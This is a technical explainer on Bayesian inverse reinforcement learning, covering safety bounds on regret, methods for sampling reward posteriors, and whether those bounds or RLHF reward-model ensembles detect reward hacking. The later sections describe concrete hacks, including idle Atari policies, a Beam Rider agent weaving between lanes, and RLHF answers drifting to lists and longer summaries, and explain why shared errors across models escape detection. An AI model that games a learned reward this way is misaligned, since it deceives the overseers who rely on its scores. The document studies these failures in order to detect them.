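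A conventional 95% confidence bound holds in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever the true reward is. Hoeffding's inequality gives the older feature-count guarantees this property, which is partly why they are so loose. A value-at-risk bound lacks this property, which allows it to be much smaller.

How much this matters depends on the prior. Brown and Niekum chose a uniform prior to avoid favouring any particular reward, but a uniform prior over eight weights makes rewards dominated by one feature very unlikely. The probability that a single feature carries more than 90% of the total weight is 8 × 0.1⁷, less than one in a million. If dropping the patient matters more than nine times as much as everything else in the hospital robot's task combined, the true reward is one of these, and a few demonstrations in which nobody drops a patient may not be enough to make such rewards plausible.

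Brown and Niekum noticed that the likelihood tends to be higher for shaped rewards, which are given for progress along the way, than for sparse rewards, which are given only at the end. They suggest that their bounds might improve on tasks with sparse rewards if the likelihood gave nearly equal weight to all rewards with the same optimal policy, since the sampler would then explore a wider range of rewards. They leave open which priors and likelihoods best suit safety bounds.

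### Two hundred gridworlds

Brown and Niekum tested the algorithm on the same 200 random grids they used to assess the older guarantees. The eight features are kinds of terrain. A robot can move up, down, left or right, but it slips to one side 30% of the time. Its task is to spend as much time as possible on good terrain, with no goal to reach. For each grid, they drew random weights for the eight terrains, computed the optimal policy and recorded demonstrations of 100 steps from it, rotating through nine starting cells. They set β to 100 because the demonstrations were optimal. At that value, a demonstrator choosing between two actions picks one that is worse by 0.05 less than 1% of the time.

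They also removed repeated state–action pairs from the demonstrations because they found that the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that occurred much more often than others. This departs from the Boltzmann model, in which seeing the same choice twice is stronger evidence than seeing it once.

The evaluation policy in one set of trials came from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The table gives the average bounds, all with δ = 0.05. Accuracy is the share of trials in which the bound was above the true regret.

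| Demonstrations | Bound at α = 0.95 | Bound at α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9372 | 1.1428 |
| 5 | 0.2532 | 0.2937 |
| 9 | 0.1328 | 0.1535 |
| Average accuracy | 0.98 | 1.0 |

The paper's text describes these figures as average bound errors (the bound minus the true regret), but its table labels them as bounds. The labels are probably right, because the figures beside them for the older method are bounds, and Brown and Niekum also treat 0.9372 as a bound in calculating their figure of 23,146 demonstrations for the older method.

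Regret in these grids cannot exceed 10, and the maximum in a typical grid is about 5. This is because the best and worst terrain differ by about 0.5 per step on average when eight weights are drawn uniformly. The bound of 0.94 after one demonstration is nearly a fifth of the typical maximum, which is informative but not yet reassuring. After nine demonstrations, the bound is below 3% of that maximum. Those demonstrations contain 900 moves, including some from every starting cell, in a grid of 81 cells.

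When the evaluation policy was instead the best one for the MAP reward, the value-at-risk bounds were again highly accurate and much tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound. Trinh and colleagues later found similar results for normalised regret on 5-by-5 grids with four features. Their bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations and were correct in almost every grid.

The accuracy figures in the 2018 experiment are weaker evidence than they look, because Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution that the algorithm uses as its prior. In that case the average coverage follows from probability theory. Write z(D) for the exact α-quantile of regret given demonstrations D. Then

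P(regret(π, R) ≤ z(D)) = E[ P(regret(π, R) ≤ z(D) | D) ] ≥ α

The inner probability is at least α by the definition of a quantile, so its average over demonstrations is also at least α. With 495 independent samples, the ranking argument gives an expected accuracy of at least 96.4% at α = 0.95 and 99.6% at α = 0.99, close to the reported 0.98 and 1.0. So the test shows that the sampler works and that treating perfect demonstrations as β = 100 does little harm, but it doesn't show how the bound performs for a reward with low prior probability. A harder test would fix such a reward, for instance one dominated by a single terrain, generate many sets of demonstrations from it, and count how often the bound holds. The tightness of the bounds is more informative, since the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

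The coverage argument also requires that the evaluation policy contain no information about the true reward beyond what the demonstrations provide. One of Brown and Niekum's experiments violates this condition. They took the policy that was optimal under the true reward and made it choose a non-optimal action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. Those actions are bad under the true reward by construction, but may look acceptable under many sampled rewards. After one demonstration, accuracy fell as the number of altered cells rose, except for the bound at α = 0.99. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even with 64 cells altered.

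All these results were obtained with optimal demonstrations and a suitable β. When the demonstrations were noisy and β was set too high, the bounds often fell below the true regret.

### Three drivers

In the driving experiment, Brown and Niekum tested whether the bound could rank existing policies correctly. A car moves faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and can stay in its lane or move left or right, including onto the verge on either side. The reward has six features, one for each of the three lanes and two verges and one for collisions. The only demonstration is 100 steps of driving in which the car changes lanes at random but never hits another car or leaves the road.

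The experiment compared three policies. The first avoids cars but prefers the right lane, the second stays on the road but changes lanes at random, ignoring other cars, and the third tries to hit cars. The table shows upper bounds on regret averaged over 20 runs, with value-at-risk at α = 0.95.

| Policy | Collisions | Value-at-risk bound | Worst-case feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
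| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly. The feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last and the one that ignores other cars first.

The feature-count bound fails because it puts all the reward weight on whichever feature differs most from the demonstration. This is usually a lane feature, since the car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision. With a discount factor of 0.9, a car that never leaves the right lane has a count of 10 for that lane, while one that divides its time evenly between three lanes has a count of about 3.3. The safe driver spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator does, so its worst-case reward penalises the right lane and ignores collisions. The driver that ignores other cars moves between lanes much as the demonstrator does,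 so its feature counts are similar to the demonstrator's.

The demonstrator kept changing lanes and steering around other cars, which a driver rewarded only for being in certain lanes would have no reason to do. The Boltzmann likelihood therefore gives such rewards little weight, and the sampler rarely draws them.

This result is encouraging, but the test was small. A random ordering of three policies is correct one time in six, and Brown and Niekum designed these three to behave very differently. They chose not to specify a numerical true reward, so the experiment tests the order of the bounds but not whether each one is high enough. They also had to estimate the action values with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, because the simulator provided no transition probabilities, and neither α nor δ accounts for errors in those estimates.

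The bounds for the first two policies are also close. The driver that ignores other cars has a bound only 0.24 higher than the driver that never hits one, because a single demonstration leaves the penalty for a collision uncertain and the prior spreads the weight evenly across six features. A user who accepted any policy with a bound below 1 would choose correctly, but with a threshold of 1.1 they would approve a car that regularly runs into others.

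## How can enough reward hypotheses be sampled?

A value-at-risk bound needs at least 59 independent rewards from the posterior at α = 0.95, and 299 at α = 0.99. Sampling these can take minutes in a small gridworld, but the same method could take months or years in a video game because it requires computing the best behaviour for each reward considered. Most faster methods restrict the rewards or approximate the posterior, which can remove the unlikely, harmful rewards that a safety bound depends on.

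### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), introduced a sampler called PolicyWalk. It gives every state its own reward and moves between neighbouring points on a fine grid of possible reward functions. Starting from a reward R and its optimal policy, each step works as follows:

1. Pick a neighbouring reward R′ at random.
2. Compute the action values of the current policy under R′.
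3. If some action now has a higher value than the policy's own choice, improve the policy by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions until none remain.
4. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′ | D) / P(R | D)), and otherwise stay at R.

The unknown constant in Bayes' rule cancels in the ratio.

The third step is needed because the Boltzmann likelihood uses optimal action values, so the probability of a single demonstrated move depends on the best plan for the rest of the task. PolicyWalk reduces this work. While the policy stays the same, its values are a linear function of the rewards, so they are quick to update. When the optimal policy changes, it usually changes only slightly, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough.

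These savings require a small task with known transition probabilities. In an Atari video game, a learner has to find the action values by playing. According to *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, each sample by standard Bayesian IRL then takes more than 10 hours of training on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century, and extra computers can't speed up a chain because each step starts from the previous one. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) considered reusing what the learner knew about the previous reward, but objected that this doesn't reliably speed up learning, and that methods that skip the new learning bound the values too loosely for accurate likelihood ratios.

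PolicyWalk's only approximation to the posterior is restricting rewards to a grid, so it gets the tail right if it runs for long enough. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with N states and a uniform prior over rewards, the walk comes within ε of the posterior after order N² log(1/ε) steps. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink as 1/N. They say this hardly matters, because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards.

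But the likelihood depends on the product of β and the reward, so shrinking the rewards without raising β means assuming a more random demonstrator. If we keep the product fixed, the bound on the number of steps contains a factor of exp(4βRmax/(1 − γ)) for every demonstrated action, where Rmax is the largest allowed reward. With β = 100, γ = 0.9 and rewards of up to 1, as in Brown and Niekum's gridworlds, each action contributes a factor of e⁴⁰⁰⁰. The walk may well converge much faster, but the theorem's bound is too large to be a useful guarantee.

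### Preferences instead of actions

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), the method in *Safe Imitation Learning*, avoids planning by using different evidence. A person compares recorded trajectories, and the likelihood is the probability of those preferences:

P(D | R) = ∏ exp(βR(τⱼ)) / ( exp(βR(τᵢ)) + exp(βR(τⱼ)) )

The product runs over the pairs in which the person preferred trajectory τⱼ to τᵢ, and R(τ) is the undiscounted sum of rewards along a trajectory. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Evaluating a proposed reward under this model requires summing rewards along the recorded trajectories, but not computing an optimal policy.

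For Atari, the reward comes from a neural network that looks at four successive screen images. Running the network on every frame again for each proposal would still be slow. Bayesian REX therefore trains the network first, freezes all but its last layer, and samples only the last layer's weights w. With k frozen features φ(s), the reward is w · φ(s), so

R(τ) = Σ w · φ(s) = w · Σ φ(s) = w · Φ(τ)

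The feature totals Φ(τ) don't depend on w, so the computer calculates them once and stores them. Dividing the top and bottom of each fraction by exp(βR(τⱼ)) then gives

P(D | w) = ∏ 1 / ( 1 + exp(−β w · (Φ(τⱼ) − Φ(τᵢ))) )

Suppose there are m demonstrations of length T, N proposals and k features, and one pass through the network takes |R| operations. Storing the totals reduces the computation from O(mTN|R|) to O(mT|R| + mkN). The Atari experiments used 12 demonstrations and 64 features. If each demonstration has 2,000 frames and a pass takes about 5 million multiplications, as the listed layer sizes roughly imply, storing the totals would reduce the multiplications per proposal from about 120 billion to 12 × 64 = 768. Generating 100,000 rewards took about 5 minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor.

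The same trick makes the bounds faster to compute. Let W be a matrix with one row of weights per sampled reward, and let Φ(π) be the evaluation policy's expected feature totals. The product WΦ(π) gives the policy's expected return under every sampled reward. For N sampled rewards, k features and |S| states, this reduces the computation time from O(N|S|³) to O(|S|³ + Nk). For the Atari games, the feature totals are averages over 100 games, and the reported quantile does not account for errors in those averages.

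However, the matrix product gives only returns. Regret also requires Vmax(R) for every sampled reward, which brings back the planning problem that Bayesian REX avoids. The best return among the available policies gives only a lower bound on Vmax(R), and therefore on regret. A guarantee relative to the demonstrator is still easy to compute, because the difference in return is w · (Φ(πdemo) − Φ(π)).

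Preferences also carry different information from actions. The Bayesian REX experiments compared Bayesian REX with Bayesian IRL on 100 random 6-by-6 grids, using the regret of the best policy for the posterior's average reward. With two optimal demonstrations, Bayesian IRL had an average regret of 0.044. With two ranked random trajectories, which provide only one comparison, Bayesian REX had an average regret of 1.779. With ten trajectories each, both had about 0.02. When Bayesian IRL received the random trajectories instead, its regret stayed near 3 because its likelihood treated them as nearly optimal. Bayesian IRL did better when both methods received only optimal demonstrations, which Bayesian REX ranked above automatically generated random ones. After 30 demonstrations, Bayesian IRL had a regret of 0.006, compared with 0.034 for Bayesian REX.

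### What makes the Bayesian REX posterior too narrow?

The frozen features are the largest approximation. The posterior covers uncertainty about the 64 weights but not about the features, so a reward that depends on something missing from the features has zero probability. The network learns its features from five tasks: predicting the action that links two frames, predicting the next frame, predicting how far apart two frames are, reconstructing the screen, and predicting the person's preferences. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored at most 180 when the features were learned without preference prediction, about 3,800 to 4,300 with preference prediction alone, and more than 5,500 with all five tasks.

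With the preference task, the same comparisons also count twice, first in choosing the features and then in weighting the rewards. The likelihood has a similar problem, because Bayesian REX treats the 66 pairs formed from twelve trajectories as 66 independent judgements. If a person ranks the trajectories from worst to best, the 11 comparisons between neighbours determine the other 55, so counting all 66 exaggerates the evidence and narrows the posterior.

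The probability the model assigns to each comparison depends on β and on the scale of the learned features. Bayesian REX sets β to 1 and scales the weights to have length 1, but doubling every feature would still have the same effect as doubling β. If two trajectories' predicted returns differ by 10, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that the person prefers the worse one. The Atari labels contained no such mistakes because they came from the true game scores. Human labels would contain some, and the method does not ensure that the error rate it assumes matches the real one.

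To make policy training easier, the prior also excludes some pessimistic rewards, those under which the lowest-ranked demonstration has a negative return. The stated justification, that adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect the ranking likelihood, holds only for trajectories of equal length, because a longer trajectory collects the constant more times. A lower bound on return depends on pessimistic rewards like the ones this prior excludes, so the bound can be too high.

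Even if the posterior is right, the sampler has to explore it. The sampler took 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th, leaving 9,750 rewards. The step size was 0.005 in all but one game, so each proposal moved the weights about 0.04 on the unit sphere. If there were no preferences, the sampler would accept every proposal, and the correlation between a weight's values in consecutive kept samples would be about 0.98. The 9,750 rewards would then have an effective sample size of about 77, meaning that they would estimate an average weight only as precisely as 77 independent draws.

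The preferences confine the walk to a smaller region, which it can cross faster, but they also make it reject proposals. The true effective sample size could therefore be higher or lower, and the paper's description of the sampler doesn't report it. The paper acknowledges that its bounds depend on rapid mixing, good features and accurate preferences.

### Sampling values instead of rewards

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the likelihood of actions and avoid planning by reversing the calculation. Finding optimal action values from a reward is hard, but finding the reward from optimal action values takes one subtraction:

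R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxᵦ Q(s′, b)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions b. If Q(s, a) is 5, the action always leads to a state whose best action is worth 4, and γ is 0.9, the reward must be 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes a table of action values, uses it directly in the Boltzmann likelihood, and computes the rewards to find their prior probability. An extra factor, a determinant, corrects for the way this calculation stretches or shrinks regions of the table. Leaving it out made little difference in practice.

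Because the calculation is smooth, ValueWalk can also use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to propose distant rewards that are still plausible. PolicyWalk's small random steps produce much more correlated samples. The table shows how many seconds each method, including a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, needs per effective sample on three grids.

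| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, 1,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk about 68 hours and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. In small tasks with known transitions, ValueWalk's only approximation is a smoothed maximum, which shouldn't thin the tail of the regret distribution much. On the smallest grid, tests showed no significant difference between the two methods' distributions for any of the nine rewards. But those tests are most sensitive near the middle of a distribution and checked one reward at a time, so they are weak evidence about the tail of regret.

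ValueWalk requires as many unknown rewards as unknown values. It therefore doesn't directly suit rewards like Brown and Niekum's, which use eight weights for 81 states, because almost no table of values corresponds to any choice of those weights.

In continuous tasks, Bajgar and colleagues replace the table with a small neural network, which had only eight hidden units for balancing a pole on a cart. Instead of averaging over all possible next states, they use only the one the demonstrator reached. A small network can't represent every set of values, so the posterior leaves out rewards whose values the network can't represent. Training on the continuous tasks took between 2 and 19 hours.

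The gridworld experiment checked mixing with R-hat, a standard statistic that compares the variation between separate chains with the variation within them. R-hat was at most 1.01 for every reward, where 1 means that the chains agree. But chains also agree if they all miss the same region. For a performance bound, a more relevant check would be the effective sample size for the yes-or-no question of whether each sampled regret exceeds the reported bound.

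In practice, researchers often keep few samples. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generally thins 200 samples to 50, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps 100, 250 or 500, depending on the environment. Both papers use the samples for active learning, where the learner chooses which demonstration to request next. A value-at-risk bound at α = 0.95 needs at least 59 samples, so 50 would be too few even if they were independent.

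### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions, usually normal ones, and adjust its parameters to fit the posterior as closely as possible. This replaces sampling from the posterior with ordinary neural-network training. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) takes this approach with AVRIL, a method that needs neither a simulator nor repeated planning. On the continuous tasks where ValueWalk took hours, AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

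AVRIL trains one network to output a mean and variance for the reward and another to output action values. For each demonstrated transition from (s, a) to (s′, a′), it maximises

log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q(R) ‖ P(R)) + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) )

The first term favours values that explain the demonstrator's action. The second penalises moving the fitted distribution q away from the prior. The third links the two networks by making the reward implied by the values likely under q. Only this term connects the reward to the demonstrations. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call it "theoretically suspect" to learn one set of values for a distribution of rewards.

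If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1 and a transition's implied reward is 0, the variance v of q appears in the formula only in ½(1 − λ) ln v − ½v, which is largest at v = 1 − λ. The reward keeps 90% of its prior variance if λ is 0.1 and 10% if λ is 0.9, and the variance collapses to zero if λ is 1 or more. This result doesn't depend on β or the number of demonstrations, so the width of the distribution reflects the tuning parameter λ and not the strength of the evidence.

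Treating the rewards of different states as independent can narrow the distribution further. If two rewards have a correlation of 0.95 under a normal posterior, the best independent fit gives each only 31% of its true standard deviation.

Bajgar and colleagues compared AVRIL with ValueWalk on a grid of nine cells, with a reward of 10 at the goal and −30 at an obstacle. AVRIL's distributions for some cells covered about a quarter of the range of ValueWalk's, and both true rewards were extremely unlikely under them. The obstacle's inferred reward was no lower than that of most other cells, because the demonstrator never entered it and AVRIL had no model of the environment. A version with such a model fixed this second problem. A bound computed from AVRIL's original posterior would have given almost no weight to the possibility that the obstacle was so harmful.

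AVRIL still produced good policies, coming close to the expert's performance on the continuous tasks after 15 demonstrations, so good performance doesn't show that the tail is accurate. Both active-learning papers tried the method and found its uncertainty estimates unreliable. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) and *X-KD* (2026), which trains a language model to imitate another, nevertheless apply its objective to language models. *X-KD* points out that AVRIL's likelihood doesn't depend on the reward, although the standard variational objective requires it to, and that the λ term compensates only indirectly.

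Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the missing uncertainty about values with a method called QVIRL. It fits a joint normal distribution to the optimal action values, including their correlations, and derives the distribution of rewards from it. The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so QVIRL approximates it with a normal variable of similar mean and variance. The method works from raw pixels in two Atari games, without the preferences that Bayesian REX needs.

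The normal distribution's tail can still be too thin. In the nine-cell grid, ValueWalk's distribution for the obstacle's reward was strongly skewed towards very negative values, which a symmetrical distribution can't reproduce.

QVIRL's objective can also make the posterior too wide. It averages the probability of each action over q before taking the logarithm, whereas the standard objective averages the logarithm. If two actions have the same mean value under q, QVIRL gives each a probability of one half, whatever the variance. A demonstrator who picked each action 500 times would provide strong evidence that the two values are nearly equal, but the likelihood term would not reduce the variance of their difference. For a safety bound, a posterior that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow. Bajgar and colleagues use ValueWalk samples to check QVIRL's calibration in gridworlds,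 but no comparable reference exists for Atari.

### Ensembles and dropout

Two substitutes that need less computation are common in deep learning. An ensemble is several networks trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. Dropout uses one network and switches off a random part of it for each prediction. The appendix of *Safe Imitation Learning* compares Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five reward networks and with 50 random dropout patterns on five Atari games.

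For each method, the appendix reports the 5% quantile of return for policies of known quality. Four of these policies, A to D, come from successive stages of training on the true score, and a fifth never presses a button and scores nothing. The table shows the number of games in which each method ranked policies correctly.

| Method | Idle policy below all four trained policies | Policy D above policy A |
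|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Ensemble | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Dropout | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The ensemble always caught the idle policy but often ranked the most trained policy below the least trained one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the idle policy in Breakout ran for about 100,000 steps in the tests of the ensemble and dropout but only 7,000 in the test of Bayesian REX.

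The quantiles also aren't quite comparable, because the ensemble and dropout quantiles combine uncertainty about the reward with luck in individual games, while Bayesian REX averages out the luck by using expected feature totals. Five networks are too few to estimate a 5% tail. Even if they were independent draws from the posterior, the worst of the five would fall in that tail only about 23% of the time.

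Dropout can supply any number of samples, but their distribution doesn't narrow as preferences accumulate. Its spread depends partly on the dropout rate, which was 50% in these tests. In Seaquest, a submarine game, dropout gave the idle policy a 5% quantile of about 10,500, compared with 214 for policy D.

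## Can the bounds rank policies and expose reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a learned reward while doing badly on the intended one. It is most likely when a policy moves far from the behaviour in the demonstrations, where the learned reward is a guess. A posterior over rewards can help detect this, because rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can still assign different values to unfamiliar behaviour. A policy that exploits the learned reward may therefore have a high average return over the posterior but a very low 5% quantile.

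### A policy that does nothing

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* tested this idea on Atari games with Bayesian REX, which samples rewards from preferences between recorded games. The table shows the Beam Rider results for the four partly trained policies (A to D) and the idle policy from the comparison with ensembles and dropout.

| Policy | Mean return | 5% quantile | True score | Steps survived |
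|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The bound ranks the four trained policies correctly and puts the idle policy far below them, although the idle policy has the highest mean return. Its mean is high only because it survives until the emulator times out. It earns about 0.001 per step on average, a twelfth of what policy A earns, but lasts 73 times as long. The longer episode also magnifies the differences between the inferred reward functions. At the 5% quantile, the idle policy loses only about 0.016 per step, but this adds up to a return of −1,557.

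The bound ranked policies A to D correctly in four of the five games, and in Seaquest it swapped two policies with nearly equal scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because sorting the policies by how long they survived does about as well. That order is correct in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, has one tie in Enduro, and swaps two policies with similar scores in Space Invaders. Better policies survive longer, so a reward based only on survival would pass this test. The experimenters noticed the correlation, so they added the idle policy.

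It is also hard to check whether the bounds hold, because the sampled returns are not in game points. The exception is a policy that scores nothing. If the true reward is a positive multiple of the score, that policy's return is zero in any unit, so a lower bound above zero is too high. The idle policy's bound was above zero in three of the five games: 1.0 in Breakout, 3.8 in Space Invaders and 842.5 in Seaquest. The prior may contribute to this, since it excludes some pessimistic rewards.

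### Unfamiliar behaviour can be good

In Breakout, the bound put the two most important cases in the wrong order. The table gives the 5% quantiles before and after the experimenters added two more ranked games.

| Policy | True score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
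| Idle, never releases the ball | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the best policy had by far the worst bound, and the idle policy ranked above policy A. *Safe Imitation Learning* offers a likely reason for the best policy's low bound. The best demonstration scored only 32, so none of the recorded games showed a player breaking the top layers of bricks, and the preferences were also consistent with a goal of hitting only the lower ones.

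A normal approximation to the posterior shows how both errors can happen. If the reward weights have mean m and covariance matrix Σ, and Φ(π) is the policy's expected feature totals, then

5% quantile of return = m · Φ(π) − 1.645 √(Φ(π)ᵀ Σ Φ(π))

The square root is large when the policy collects features whose weights are uncertain. The preferences constrain the weights only through differences between the feature totals of the ranked games. Twelve games have at most 11 independent differences, so with 64 features the preferences provide no information about the weights in at least 53 independent directions. A policy that collects features in those directions gets a poor bound, whether it is cheating or playing better than any demonstrator, but a policy that exploits behavior the sampled rewards consistently score highly gets a good bound.

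Seaquest seems to be a case of such agreement. The idle policy's 5% quantile of 842.5 is about 15 times policy D's mean return of 55.8. The better games in the demonstrations probably lasted longer, in which case nearly all the sampled rewards could have assigned high value to staying alive.

A policy trained on the inferred reward can benefit from the same kind of agreement. In another Beam Rider test, the experimenters compared the first 2,000 steps of three policies, so survival time could not affect the result. One policy was a real reward hack, learned from an earlier version of Bayesian REX, that moved back and forth between two lanes of enemy fire. It scored 2.2 and had the lowest bound, 10.2. But the policy trained on the final version's MAP reward scored 649 with a bound of 38.1, while a policy trained on the true score scored 2,135 with a bound of only 19.5. Two valid lower bounds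 can be in the wrong order, so this doesn't prove that either bound was too high. Still, a user who chose the policy with the higher bound would have got a 70% lower score.

The results also depend heavily on the learned features. In 2019, Brown and Niekum ran the Breakout test with the same 12 demonstrations but with features learned only from the preferences. The idle policy's bound was then −134.9 and the MAP policy's was 75.7, so the method got both right. The idle policy ran for 99,994 steps in that test and 7,000 in the later one, but a longer run would not have corrected the later result. While the screen stays the same, the return under each reward grows in proportion to time, so the idle policy's quantile of 1.0 would have grown to about 14, above those of all four trained policies. In Enduro, a racing game, the 2019 version made the opposite mistake and gave its lowest bound to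 the policy with the highest score.

In Breakout, the experimenters added one game by the MAP policy, which they ranked above all the demonstrations, and one by the idle policy, which they ranked below them. In Seaquest, adding a single segment of idle play lowered the idle policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2. These corrections are easy to make, but someone has to watch the behaviour and recognise what is wrong with it. (A learner can also choose which behaviour to ask about.) The experimenters then retested the same policies, so the results don't show whether the corrected posterior would catch a different hack. It is therefore worth watching a policy's behaviour before rejecting it for a poor bound or accepting it for a good one.

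### Human players

One experimenter also recorded themselves playing well, badly or deceptively. All recordings of a given game in the table have the same length, so surviving longer gives no advantage.

| Game | Behaviour | True score | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Plays well | 1,092 | 5.8 |
| Beam Rider | Tries but plays badly | 396 | 4.5 |
| Beam Rider | Moves and fires but avoids hitting enemies | 176 | 2.4 |
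| Beam Rider | Steers into enemy fire | 0 | 0.8 |
| Enduro | Plays well | 177 | −113.2 |
| Enduro | Alternately passes cars and falls back | 44 | −130.4 |
| Enduro | Stays beside the last car | 0 | −160.6 |
| Enduro | Rams other cars | 0 | −214.3 |

The bounds rank the behaviours correctly in both games. The most impressive case is the player who only pretended to shoot, because ranking that player correctly requires a reward that separates hitting enemies from merely firing. However, the mean returns give the same order, so these tests support the learned reward more than the use of a low quantile. The tests also use only one recording of each behaviour.

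In Space Invaders the recordings differed in length, and the survival problem returned. A player who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing had a bound of 39.0, while one who shot only every other column of aliens and scored 315 had a bound of 25.9. When only the first 600 steps of each game were used, the three highest-scoring players had the three highest bounds, although the second and third were swapped.

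### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers can then optimise for the reward model's score by generating n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-n), or by training the language model with reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With enough optimisation, the score can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls.

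Researchers have mostly measured uncertainty here with ensembles instead of sampling a posterior. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared averaging the five scores with two rules that are more cautious: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Taking the lowest score is like using a low quantile, but for each answer separately and with only five samples.

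Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the training data and to measure the results. When they flipped a quarter of the labels and chose from up to 12,500 answers, choosing by average score eventually led to worse answers, but choosing by either of the two cautious rules did not. The ensembles' final results were up to about 75% better than those of single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

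In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human-labelled data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretraining run with ensembles whose members came from different runs.

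Eisenstein and colleagues first had to give the models a common zero point. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, so the lowest of five scores might just come from the model with the lowest zero point. They added a training penalty that pulled the scores for each pair of answers towards a sum of zero.

In a summarisation task with best-of-n, a larger reward model preferred the selected summaries to the original model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with one that did not. Reinforcement learning still produced hacks that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

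- A chat assistant trained to be helpful came to write about half its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries trained on people's preferences doubled in length and copied about twice as much of the source text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

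Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the answers from the reward models' training data. An ensemble of reward models can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in that data. Far from the data, its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, so each model could learn that longer is better without having seen a summary long enough to be bad. The models then agree because they learned from the same data, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

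### What can disagreement detect?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this argument into mathematical form. Suppose there are J reward models, each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their average. As ρ approaches 1, disagreement falls to zero while the average remains as unreliable as a single model. With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the error variance to 0.6σ², and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5σ².

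Searching for high scores makes the remaining error more harmful. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate for the highest-scoring of K answers is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the average error across models. For 32 answers, this bound is 2.63σ with one model, where σ is the standard deviation of a single model's error. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound falls to 2.04σ with five models and 1.86σ with infinitely many.

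Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If we add any pattern of values across the answers to the true quality and subtract it from every model's error, the scores stay the same. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether an answer is better or every model overrates it by the same amount. The same argument applies to rewards sampled from a posterior. If a missing feature biases all of them in the same way, the low quantile won't show it.

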